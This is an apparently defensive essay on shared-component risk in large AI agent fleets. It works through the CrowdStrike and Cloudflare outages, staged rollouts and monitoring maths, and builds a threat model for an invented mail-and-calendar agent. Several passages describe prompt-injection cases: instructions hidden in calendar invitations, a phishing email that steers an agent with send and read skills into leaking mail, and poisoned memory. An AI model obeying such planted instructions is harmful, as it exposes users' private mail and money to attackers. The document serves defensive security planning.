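A company that divides its users between two models has to test its instructions on both, learn how each one fails, and repeat this work whenever either supplier releases a new version. Halving the number of users on each model does not necessarily halve the risk.

In the earlier example, a million users share one model that has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each year. Moving half of them to a second model with the same independent chance works like splitting the service into segments. The largest likely compromise then affects 500,000 users instead of a million, which may justify using a second model. But compromises are twice as common, so the expected number of victims is still 1,000 a year.

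If the models share weaknesses, adding the second one can increase the expected number of victims. Suppose an attack that breaks one model has an 80% chance of also breaking the other. A successful attack then reaches an average of 500,000 + 0.8 × 500,000 = 900,000 people. With two models to attack, the yearly chance of a success is about 0.2%, so the expected number of victims rises to about 1,800 a year. Attackers might try less hard against smaller targets. If that halved the chance for each model, the expected number would be 900, slightly lower than with one model.

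Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so 80% is not absurd, though nobody has measured it for attacks on commercial assistants. Using two different models also doesn't help against an attack on something both use, such as a connector or a document collection. It helps most when the expected threat is a software flaw or an outage at one supplier.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

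On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* reports that the company had about 29,000 customers, so one mistake at a single supplier, with no attacker involved, disrupted a large number of organisations on the same day.

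According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained new rules for recognising suspicious activity. Rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. This mismatch had done no harm since February because all the earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position. One of the new rules checked for something specific there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist. The whole computer crashed because part of the program runs in the core of Windows.

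Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike had run a stress test and 12 automated test cases, and it had already released other rules of the same type without trouble. Neither the tests nor the earlier rules required the program to read the 21st value. A separate program checked the new rules, but it was written on the assumption that the program on each computer would supply all 21 values.

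CrowdStrike already released changes to the Falcon program itself in stages, starting with its own computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It sent out new rules faster because they were meant to respond to new kinds of attack. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* adds that the rules had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as the software. The people managing the rules and software may have seen them as different things, but either could crash a computer.

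Recovery took days, partly because Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so an affected computer could crash again before downloading a corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still offline on 24 July was higher than 3%.

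CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch, added a check before the program reads a value, and began testing every position with specific values. These changes deal with this fault and others like it. The company also made two changes that would limit a fault nobody had foreseen:

- New rules first go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data from the computers before it continues, and it can withdraw the rules if there are problems.
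- Customers can choose where and when they receive new rules.

A staged rollout would very probably have contained the July fault, because computers that crash immediately are easy to notice. It would do little against a dormant malicious rule.

### What if everyone needs the fix immediately?

Releasing a fix in stages leaves some users without it while attackers may already be using the flaw. Cloudflare, whose network delivers websites' traffic and filters out attacks, ran into this problem on 5 December 2025 while protecting its customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025).

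Cloudflare released its main change gradually. During that release, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off, expecting no effect on customers. They did this through a system that reaches every server within seconds, and the command exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic had errors for about 25 minutes.

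The command had spread everywhere after one minute, and automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes later. Finding the cause and starting to reverse the change took another 21 minutes. The reversal then reached the whole network in about a minute. A system that spreads faults quickly can also spread repairs quickly, so a provider that slows down every change also slows down its repairs. The provider could keep a fast route only for returning to a version that recently worked, but it would have to stop attackers from using that route to bring back an old version with a known flaw.

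The errors affected only customers who were on the older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software and had a particular set of rules. The newer version, written in a different programming language, didn't have the bug, so running two versions limited the damage in this case. But if Cloudflare had tried the command first on customers with the newer version, it would have seen nothing wrong, so a test group has to include the different set-ups that customers use.

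Whether to release a fix gradually or all at once depends on how fast attackers are harming people. Suppose a flaw lets them harm some number of users every hour, out of a million, and the fix has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the provider releases it to everyone now, a faulty fix would harm all million users, which is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 victims on average. If the provider spreads the release evenly over a day, a faulty fix would harm only the first 1%, which is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 victims on average, but the average user would stay exposed to attacks for 12 hours. If both harms are equally bad, the gradual release is better when attackers harm fewer than (10,000 − 100) ÷ 12 = 825 users an hour.

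The provider may also be able to block the attack with a simple temporary measure and then release the full fix in stages. Fiat Chrysler did this when it blocked the route to its cars through the mobile network. But the Cloudflare outage shows that turning something off isn't always safer than adding something new.

Either way, the provider can protect all its users within a day, instead of the months it can take when people have to update their own computers. Being able to repair one system for everyone is the main security benefit of a centrally run service, and it comes from the same shared component that makes a mass attack possible. Customers who take back some control lose part of that benefit. For example, a CrowdStrike customer who delays every new rule by a week will avoid many faulty ones, but its protection will always be a week out of date.

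Cloudflare had suffered an outage of more than two hours on 18 November, also after a near-instant change across its network, according to InfoQ (2026). By May 2026 the company had finished a programme to prevent such events. Cloudflare says that in most cases it now releases configuration changes gradually, checks the network's health as it goes, and reverses them automatically if something breaks. It has also divided one of its main services into separate copies for different groups of customers. It updates the copy for free customers first, so those customers will encounter most of the faults that the process catches. In one week it started more than 50 releases of that service, with several in progress at once, which shows that staged updates can still be frequent.

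### Limits, emergency stops and recovery

A staged rollout controls how fast a change spreads, but agents can still do a lot of damage quickly once they have it. A provider can limit this damage by capping the fleet's total actions. For example, suppose 100,000 agents together normally make at most 5,000 payments an hour to new recipients, and the provider sets a limit of 8,000. If compromised agents try to make 200,000 an hour and the provider needs two hours to stop them, at most 16,000 payments go out instead of 400,000.

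A limit on each agent would be much weaker than a fleet-wide one. If each agent could make five such payments an hour, the fleet could make 500,000 without any compromised agent exceeding its limit. But the fleet-wide limit would hold up legitimate payments on an unusually busy day, and an attacker could deliberately use up the allowance to block everyone else. Careful attackers could also add 2,000 fraudulent payments an hour to a busy fleet for weeks without reaching the limit.

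Once the provider notices an attack, an emergency stop can halt the agents. It must also cancel their access tokens, because an attacker who has copied the tokens can use them without the agents. Stopping the agents abruptly may leave some tasks half done, such as a payment that has been sent but not recorded in the accounts.

Engineers also have to decide in advance what happens when a component fails. Cloudflare now keeps using the last working configuration where it can, and otherwise chooses case by case between letting traffic through and blocking it. If its bot detection fails, it lets traffic through, because a few unwanted bots do less harm than an unreachable website. Blocking is safer for an agent that can delete a company's files. Keeping the last working configuration protects against a damaged file, but a malicious file in the correct format wouldn't trigger this fallback.

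Cloudflare also found that an outage could lock out the people who had to repair it, because the company protected its own systems with its own products. Only a handful of employees had emergency access. The company added backup ways into 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026. Discovering in a drill that a backup password no longer works is less disruptive than discovering it during an outage, although the drill takes many people away from other work for a day.

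Adding safeguards can cause failures. One aim of Cloudflare's programme was to replace risky manual steps with automatic ones. A change to automate how it removes customers' internet addresses from a service led to another outage on 20 February 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Can detection help when harm is irreversible?

Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem that seems to leave little room for monitoring. It concerns a large fleet in which a share g of the agents depends on a common component. A shared shock, such as a compromise of that component, has probability p. During the shock, each exposed agent takes an irreversible harmful action with probability φ. At other times, and for agents that aren't exposed, the probability is φ₀. Each action does an amount θ of harm, and preventive measures remove a share c of the extra risk that the shock brings. If p is no greater than 1 − τ, where 1 − τ is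 the share of worst cases being averaged, the average harm per agent in those cases approaches:

θφ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − c) × p ÷ (1 − τ)

The formula includes neither the size of the fleet nor detection. The provider can lower the part that comes from the shock only by preventing the action or reducing the share of agents exposed.

Suppose a million agents each hold the only copy of one user's records. Let φ₀ be 0 and φ be 1, so that a compromise makes every exposed agent delete its records, and count each deletion as one unit of harm. With a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise, the worst 1% of years average g × (1 − c) × 0.1 deletions per agent. If all the agents are exposed (g = 1) and nothing prevents deletion (c = 0), that is 100,000 users. If half of the agents stop using the shared component (g = 0.5) and the provider blocks 80% of the deletions by the rest (c = 0.8), the average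 falls to 0.01 per agent, or 10,000 users. This reduction holds only if the agents that leave do not move to another component that is just as risky. The theorem covers only one shock, and the example with two models shows how a second can cancel the gain.

Detection is missing from the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring acts only after the irreversible action, when it is too late to prevent it. They acknowledge that in their single-agent version, the minimum harm would shrink in proportion to 1 − q if reviewers could block a share q of the actions. They call the strict result a claim about how a particular system works, which someone has to defend for each system.

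The assumption fits some actions much better than others. An agent can send a private file to a stranger in a fraction of a second, and nobody can call it back. But many services keep deleted files for a while, and a bank can hold a transfer before it becomes final. Monitoring can help if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the action becomes permanent

If a provider needs two hours to notice bad transfers and one more to cancel them, a 24-hour hold lets it cancel every bad transfer it notices, but a two-hour hold ends before it can cancel any. Nagaraj and Lee reasonably classify such a delay as prevention, because somebody has to build it into the system beforehand. However, unless somebody also monitors the held transfers, a 24-hour hold only delays the theft by a day.

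Detection can also protect later victims even when each action is immediately irreversible. If compromised agents delete the records of 10,000 users an hour, out of a million, and the provider stops them after three hours, 970,000 users keep their records. In another chapter, Nagaraj and Lee show that no monitoring policy changes the chance of at least one irreversible event. Responding to the first event can't change that chance, but it can reduce how many follow by taking away the agents' access.

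An attacker who expects this will try to make every agent act at once, perhaps with a hidden rule that triggers at a set time. If the service lets a million deletions through in a minute, even excellent monitoring will come too late for nearly everyone. A fleet-wide limit of 10,000 deletions an hour would stretch the same attack over 100 hours. The limit is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, but how many people it protects depends on how soon someone notices the attack.

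The theorem is most convincing as a guide to what to fix first. If an agent never needs to delete backups, removing that permission protects every user without anyone having to notice a problem. Companies may still do too little prevention, because they pay for it themselves while some of the benefit goes to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, Nagaraj and Lee found that requiring each firm to adopt the level of prevention that was best for the whole group lowered expected harm by 39%, though the exact figure depends on numbers they chose for illustration.

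### When the defences become targets

Falcon was installed on millions of computers to protect them. An attacker who took over its update channel could have sent a malicious file to the same machines, and might have done worse than crash them. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used its emergency stop for faulty rules. They had used the stop successfully several times, but never on a rule of that kind. A provider should therefore test an emergency stop on every kind of thing it may have to turn off.

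An emergency stop that can halt every agent is also useful to an attacker who wants to shut down the service or demand a ransom. The stop is safer if it can only halt agents, and if one person can trigger it but two must approve a restart. This keeps it quick to use in an emergency and limits what an attacker gains from one stolen password, although the attacker could still cause an outage. Backup access involves the same trade-off, since each of Cloudflare's 18 new routes helps engineers during an outage but also gives intruders another way to try to get in.

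Monitoring tools often need to read every user's conversations, so a break-in there could expose as much as a break-in at the assistant. Like an assistant and a filter with the same base model, monitors can also share mistakes. If N monitors based on one model each make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two is r, averaging their readings reduces the variance of the error to this fraction of a single monitor's:

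(1 − r) ÷ N + r

With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand monitors give 0.8 ÷ 1,000 + 0.2 ≈ 0.2, the same as five independent ones.

An attacker may also take over some of the monitors. If the provider averages their readings, a single compromised monitor can shift the result by any amount by reporting an extreme value. The median stays within bounds as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that using the median makes detection take about 57% longer under their assumptions, because it uses the uncompromised monitors' readings less efficiently. But the median doesn't protect against an attacker who controls a channel that updates all the monitors, because that attacker can take over more than half of them at once.

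## What would a threat model for a widely used AI agent contain?

Suppose a company runs Mailhand, an invented AI agent that manages people's mail and calendars. Two million people use its calendar, and 600,000 of them have also connected a mailbox. Mailhand checks for new events and messages at least once an hour for each user. Users have to approve the replies it drafts, but it sends calendar invitations without approval. All figures about Mailhand are illustrative, and a real team would use its own.

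*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) models a similar agent, which monitors a user's office inbox, acts when mail arrives and saves notes on each interaction to its memory. OWASP has published an example threat model of another, an "Enterprise Copilot" connected to a user's mail, files and calendar. Both cover a single user's agent. The layout here draws on them and on the FDA's multi-patient harm view, which traces the routes from shared parts to the people who depend on them. The layout adds the number of people at the end of each route.

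### List the shared parts and who can change them

| Shared part | Who can change it | Users reached | Time to reach them | Time to detect an attack | What the provider can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's staff, 5 employees who choose the version | 2,000,000 | 1 hour | Weeks | Actions already taken on bad answers |
| System prompt | 25 employees, 1 automated publishing account | 2,000,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour | Payments made on bad advice |
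| Token store | 4 administrators, 200 servers that use it | 600,000 | Minutes to copy, 8 hours to use | 10 days | Theft of mail |
| Skill registry | 3,000 outside developers | 90,000 for the most popular skill | 1 day | 3 weeks | Theft of data by the skill |
| Automatic updates | 6 release engineers, the maintainers of 400 packages | 1,900,000 | 1 day | 1 day | Theft of passwords and keys |
| Popular outside content | Whoever publishes it | 150,000 for the most popular calendar | 1 hour | 6 hours | Mail already sent out |

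The second column is easier to check as a drawing, with a line from each person or account to every part they can change. The drawing should include people who can give themselves access. If 12 help-desk employees can reset the passwords of the 25 prompt editors, 37 people can change the prompt. The drawing may also show that one administrator's account can both publish prompts and open the token store, so a single stolen password would give an attacker access to both.

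The last row is easy to leave out because the provider doesn't own the content. But if 150,000 users subscribe to the same public calendar of football fixtures, whoever edits that calendar can put text into the input of 150,000 agents.

The numbers for the skill registry may be too low if they count only malicious skills. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had one harmless skill that read mail and another that sent it. When a user asked the agent to check their mail and handle what was needed, a phishing email in the inbox got the agent to send private messages to the attacker. The attack failed without the sending skill. Mailhand can already read mail, so a harmless skill that sends messages without approval would expose everyone who installed it to the same attack. Signatures don't solve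 the registry's problems, because a skill may fetch code and instructions after someone has signed its files (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

Detection times are the hardest entries to estimate. The estimates of three weeks for skills and ten days for tokens roughly match how long detection took in the skills.sh campaign and the thefts through Drift. The estimate of one hour for the system prompt is optimistic. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, to make its answers shorter. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line after four days. It had made two other harmful changes in the preceding weeks, each affecting different users at different times. Anthropic writes that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from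 normal variation.

A team should compare its detection time with the time an attack needs to reach every user, even though nobody was attacking Claude Code and a fraudulent link may be easier to spot than slightly worse code. If Mailhand's staff noticed a bad prompt after 15 minutes, about 500,000 users would have received it, and after an hour all two million would have.

### Write each attack as a story

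Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, suggests writing attacks in the form product teams use for features: who wants what, and to what end. If nobody can say who the attacker would be, he considers the story a worry more than a threat. For Mailhand, three of the stories are:

- As someone with a prompt editor's password, I want to add a line about payments, so that users send money to my page.
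- As an intruder on the provider's servers, I want to copy the token store, so that I can read every connected mailbox.
- As someone who has taken over a popular public calendar, I want to hide instructions in an event, so that the agents reading it send me their users' mail.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out something close to the calendar attack in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hiding instructions in the titles of meeting invitations. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini assistants about upcoming events, the assistants followed the hidden instructions. In different tests, the assistants deleted an event, leaked the titles of meetings and opened the windows of a flat. Google has since added defences. Mailhand could leak private mail by copying it into an invitation addressed to the attacker, which is one of OWASP's examples for its copilot.

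Each story then needs an estimate of how many people it would harm:

- **Altered prompt:** In the hour before anyone notices, 0.5% of the two million users ask about a payment and see the fraudulent link. That is 10,000 people. One in ten pays, so 1,000 people lose an average of $300 each, or $300,000 in total.
- **Stolen tokens:** The thief copies the store in minutes and reads 20 mailboxes a second. Reading all 600,000 takes 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. The provider notices after ten days.
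- **Shared calendar:** Of the 150,000 subscribers, 30% have connected a mailbox, and the hidden instructions work on 40% of their agents. That makes 150,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 18,000 people whose mail the attacker receives.

These are counts of users. The stolen mailboxes also hold messages from friends, patients and customers who may never have heard of Mailhand.

### Rate the harm to one user, then to all

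Nassi and colleagues adapted a car-industry method to rate the harm to a single user. They score financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately and use the highest score. They rate a loss of between $100 and $1,000 as moderate and the theft of someone's email as critical.

| | Altered prompt | Stolen tokens | Shared calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to one user | Moderate | Critical | Critical |
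| Users exposed | 2,000,000 | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| Users harmed | 1,000 | Up to 600,000 | 18,000 |

Stealing the token store is no worse than hijacking the calendar if we consider only the first row. The likelihood score doesn't account for the number of users affected either. Nassi and colleagues calculate it by averaging six other factors, including the attacker's equipment, expertise and preparation time. They do note that an attacker can reach more people with hardly any extra effort, just by sending more invitations.

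It is safer to rate access to a shared component by the worst thing it allows than by a single scenario. The altered prompt looks the mildest only because this attacker chose to write about payments. Someone with the same password could have told every agent to send out its user's mail, putting up to 600,000 mailboxes at risk.

### How many people can the provider help?

Suppose Mailhand's support staff can close 4,000 cases a day, and everyday problems account for 3,000 of them, leaving room for 1,000 more. Suppose also that one in five people who hear that an attack may have affected their money or mail asks for help.

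| Attack | People to warn | Requests for help | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt, with records of who saw the link | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Altered prompt, without those records | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 400 |
| Stolen tokens | 600,000 | 120,000 | 120 |
| Shared calendar | 18,000 | 3,600 | About 4 |

The first two rows describe the same attack with the same 1,000 victims. Without records, the provider has to warn every user, and the people who lost money wait in the same queue as hundreds of thousands who didn't.

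The provider can use the same figures to set a limit on reach. If it wants everyone to get help within a week, then:

largest acceptable reach = 7 days × 1,000 requests a day ÷ 0.2 = 35,000 people

No single change, stolen credential or piece of outside content should affect more than 35,000 people before the provider can stop it. A team that works only from a certification standard might not set such a limit. Schneider found no requirement in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, for an emergency stop or for limits on how far damage can spread between an agent that plans and one that acts.

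If the provider doubled its spare support capacity, a limit based on that capacity would rise to 70,000, though losing one's private mail would be just as bad as before. The threat model therefore also needs some absolute rules. Microsoft advises teams to ask which actions their system should never take. For Mailhand, one answer might be sending text from a mailbox to a new address without the user's approval, which its invitations currently do.

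### What a staged rollout does for the system prompt

If the provider sends a bad prompt to everyone and notices after an hour, the number of people who receive it is:

100% × 2,000,000 = 2,000,000

If it first releases the prompt to 1% of users for two hours, and again notices after an hour, the number is:

1% × 2,000,000 = 20,000

The first stage is within the limit of 35,000. About 100 people see the fraudulent link instead of 10,000, and ten pay instead of 1,000, so the total loss falls from $300,000 to $3,000.

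This assumes that the provider notices the problem just as quickly with a hundredth of the users, which it won't if it relies on complaints. If one victim in 20 complains within the hour, the full release produces 50 complaints and the small one an average of half a complaint. After two hours, the bad prompt would go out to everyone else. Automatically comparing the two groups would work much better. If 100 answers in the test group link to a payment page that never appears among the other 1,980,000 users, a program could alert the provider within minutes.

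Subtler faults take longer to detect. Suppose users normally rate 80% of answers as good, a bad prompt lowers that to 77%, and the test group gives 200 ratings an hour. The provider would need about 1,400 ratings, or seven hours of testing, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, so a two-hour stage would probably miss it. Testing several changes at once could make detection harder, as overlapping changes did at Anthropic.

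The publishing system also has to enforce the stages, because if a prompt editor can skip them by marking a change as urgent, anyone with that editor's password can too.

### Why a staged rollout does nothing for the token store

Staging changes wouldn't protect Mailhand against theft of its token store. The store already holds all 600,000 tokens, so a thief who copies it could compromise every connected mailbox, whether the latest prompt has gone to 1% of users or to all of them.

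Installing updates in stages limits the theft from a malicious update only if the servers that get it first can't open every token. Suppose the provider installs each update on two of its 200 servers first. If every server can open every token, malware on either of the two can steal them all. The theft is limited to 1% of the tokens only if those two servers together can open no more than 1%.

The provider could instead split the store. With a limit of 35,000, it needs at least 18 parts, since 600,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 17.1. If it uses 20, each part holds 30,000 tokens and has its own key and administrators.

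Slowing down access to the store would achieve little. Mailhand uses every token at least once an hour, so a thief could copy them all in an hour without exceeding the normal rate. Mail services could help more by accepting a token only with a second key that never leaves the provider's servers. A copied store would then be useless elsewhere, though an intruder who stayed on the servers could still read mail.

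### Limit what hidden instructions can do

A staged rollout doesn't help with the shared calendar either, because the attacker publishes the event and Mailhand reads it. Filters might catch some hidden instructions, but the published threat models suggest concentrating on what happens when others get through.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) examines a personal agent that handles customer support mail for a small booking business. To steal data, a malicious customer has to get the agent to follow hidden instructions and then get the data out. The easiest route to each step sets that step's likelihood, and the harder step sets the likelihood of the whole attack. With the agent's default settings, the risk scored the maximum of 9. Running the agent's commands in an isolated environment with no network access did not lower the score, because the agent could still send data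 out by email or in a link. Adding a list of permitted recipients and removing suspicious links cut the score to 3. Getting the agent to follow hidden instructions remained just as easy, because it still had to read customers' mail.

These scores are expert judgements, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, but the same reasoning applies to Mailhand. The provider could require the user's approval for any invitation to a new address. If 5% of users approve without looking, the calendar attack succeeds against 18,000 × 0.05 = 900 people instead of 18,000. Users would get an extra request each time they invite a new contact, and too many requests would raise the share who approve without looking.

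A team should also question its ratings after it adds controls. With five proposed defences in place, Nassi and colleagues lower the likelihood of their attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely", because an attacker would need an expert, powerful computers and months of preparation. Their scores for the six factors add up to 7, an average of about 1.17, which is just below the cut-off of 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the theft of a user's email from a medium risk to a high one.

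### Plan the warnings and the recovery

The order of the steps matters most after a token theft. If the tokens allow Mailhand to delete mail, the thief can delete the provider's warnings, so the provider should cancel the tokens first. If the mail services can process 200 cancellations a second, cancelling all 600,000 tokens takes 50 minutes. Emailing the warnings at 500,000 an hour takes another 72 minutes, so a notice inside Mailhand would reach some people sooner. The warning should tell users to check their other accounts, because anyone who can read a person's mail can often reset that person's passwords elsewhere.

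Cancelling tokens and warning users is quick because both are automated, but 120,000 people would then want to talk to someone. Even if temporary staff tripled the spare capacity, clearing those requests would take 40 days. The provider could let people reconnect their mailboxes without help and keep its staff for those who report actual misuse. Splitting the token store would help more, because a theft of 30,000 tokens would produce about 6,000 requests, which the existing staff could clear in six days.

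After an altered prompt, the provider restores the old text, finds the people who saw the link and refunds those who paid.

After deleting the event from the shared calendar, the provider would need to check the memories of all 150,000 subscribers' agents, including those that didn't send anything. OWASP describes an attack on its copilot in which poisoned memory leaks data every time the user returns, and recommends keeping earlier copies of an agent's memory so that it can be restored.

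### Decide what triggers a review

The FDA recommends that manufacturers update a device's risk documents when they identify new threats, vulnerabilities, assets or harms. It also recommends assessing each version still in use, because devices that haven't been updated may face different risks. Mailhand has 100,000 users who don't receive automatic updates, so the entry in the threat model stays open even after the other 1.9 million receive a fix.

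Growth should trigger a review as well, and the limit of 35,000 shows when. Mailhand's team would look at the threat model again if:

- the service passes 3.5 million users, because 1% of them would then exceed the limit
- connected mailboxes pass 700,000, because each of the 20 stores would then hold more than 35,000 tokens
- more than about 117,000 users subscribe to one outside source, because 30% of them would have a connected mailbox
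- spare support capacity falls below about 860 requests a day, because the staff could no longer clear a theft of 30,000 tokens in a week
- a drill shows that the team needs more than two hours to notice a bad prompt
- the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

The football calendar, with 150,000 subscribers, already meets the third condition.

### A table to copy

The entries marked (J) are judgements or depend on one.

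| | Altered system prompt | Theft of the token store | Instructions in a shared calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | 25 editors, 12 help-desk staff, 1 publishing account | 4 administrators, anyone who controls one of 200 servers | Whoever controls the calendar |
| Users exposed | 2,000,000 | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| Time to reach them | 1 hour | Minutes to copy, 8 hours to use (J) | 1 hour |
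| Time to detect | 1 hour (J) | 10 days (J) | 6 hours (J) |
| Harm to one user | Moderate (J) | Critical (J) | Critical (J) |
| Users harmed | 1,000 (J) | Up to 600,000 | 18,000 (J) |
| What the provider can't undo | Payments it can't recover | Theft of mail | Theft of mail |
| Limit on reach | 35,000 (J) | 35,000 (J) | 35,000 (J) |
| Main control | Second approval, then 1% of users for two hours | 20 stores with separate keys and administrators | User approves invitations to new addresses |
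| Reach with the control | 20,000 exposed, 10 harmed (J) | 30,000 | 900 harmed (J) |
| First response | Restore the text, find who saw the link | Cancel the tokens, then warn | Block the event, check memories |
| Days to clear requests, before and after the control | 2, then under 1 (J) | 120, then 6 (J) | 4, then under 1 (J) |
| Review when | Users pass 3.5 million (J) | Mailboxes pass 700,000 (J) | A source passes 117,000 subscribers (J) |

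Two teams at the same company should agree on the unmarked entries, because both can look up access rights, connected mailboxes and subscribers. They could reasonably differ on the marked entries, and some of those differences would change the design. A team that expected one person in ten to ask for help, instead of one in five, would set the limit at 70,000 and need only nine token stores. A team that thought a bad prompt could go unnoticed for four days, as happened at Anthropic, would conclude that a two-hour stage protects almost nobody.
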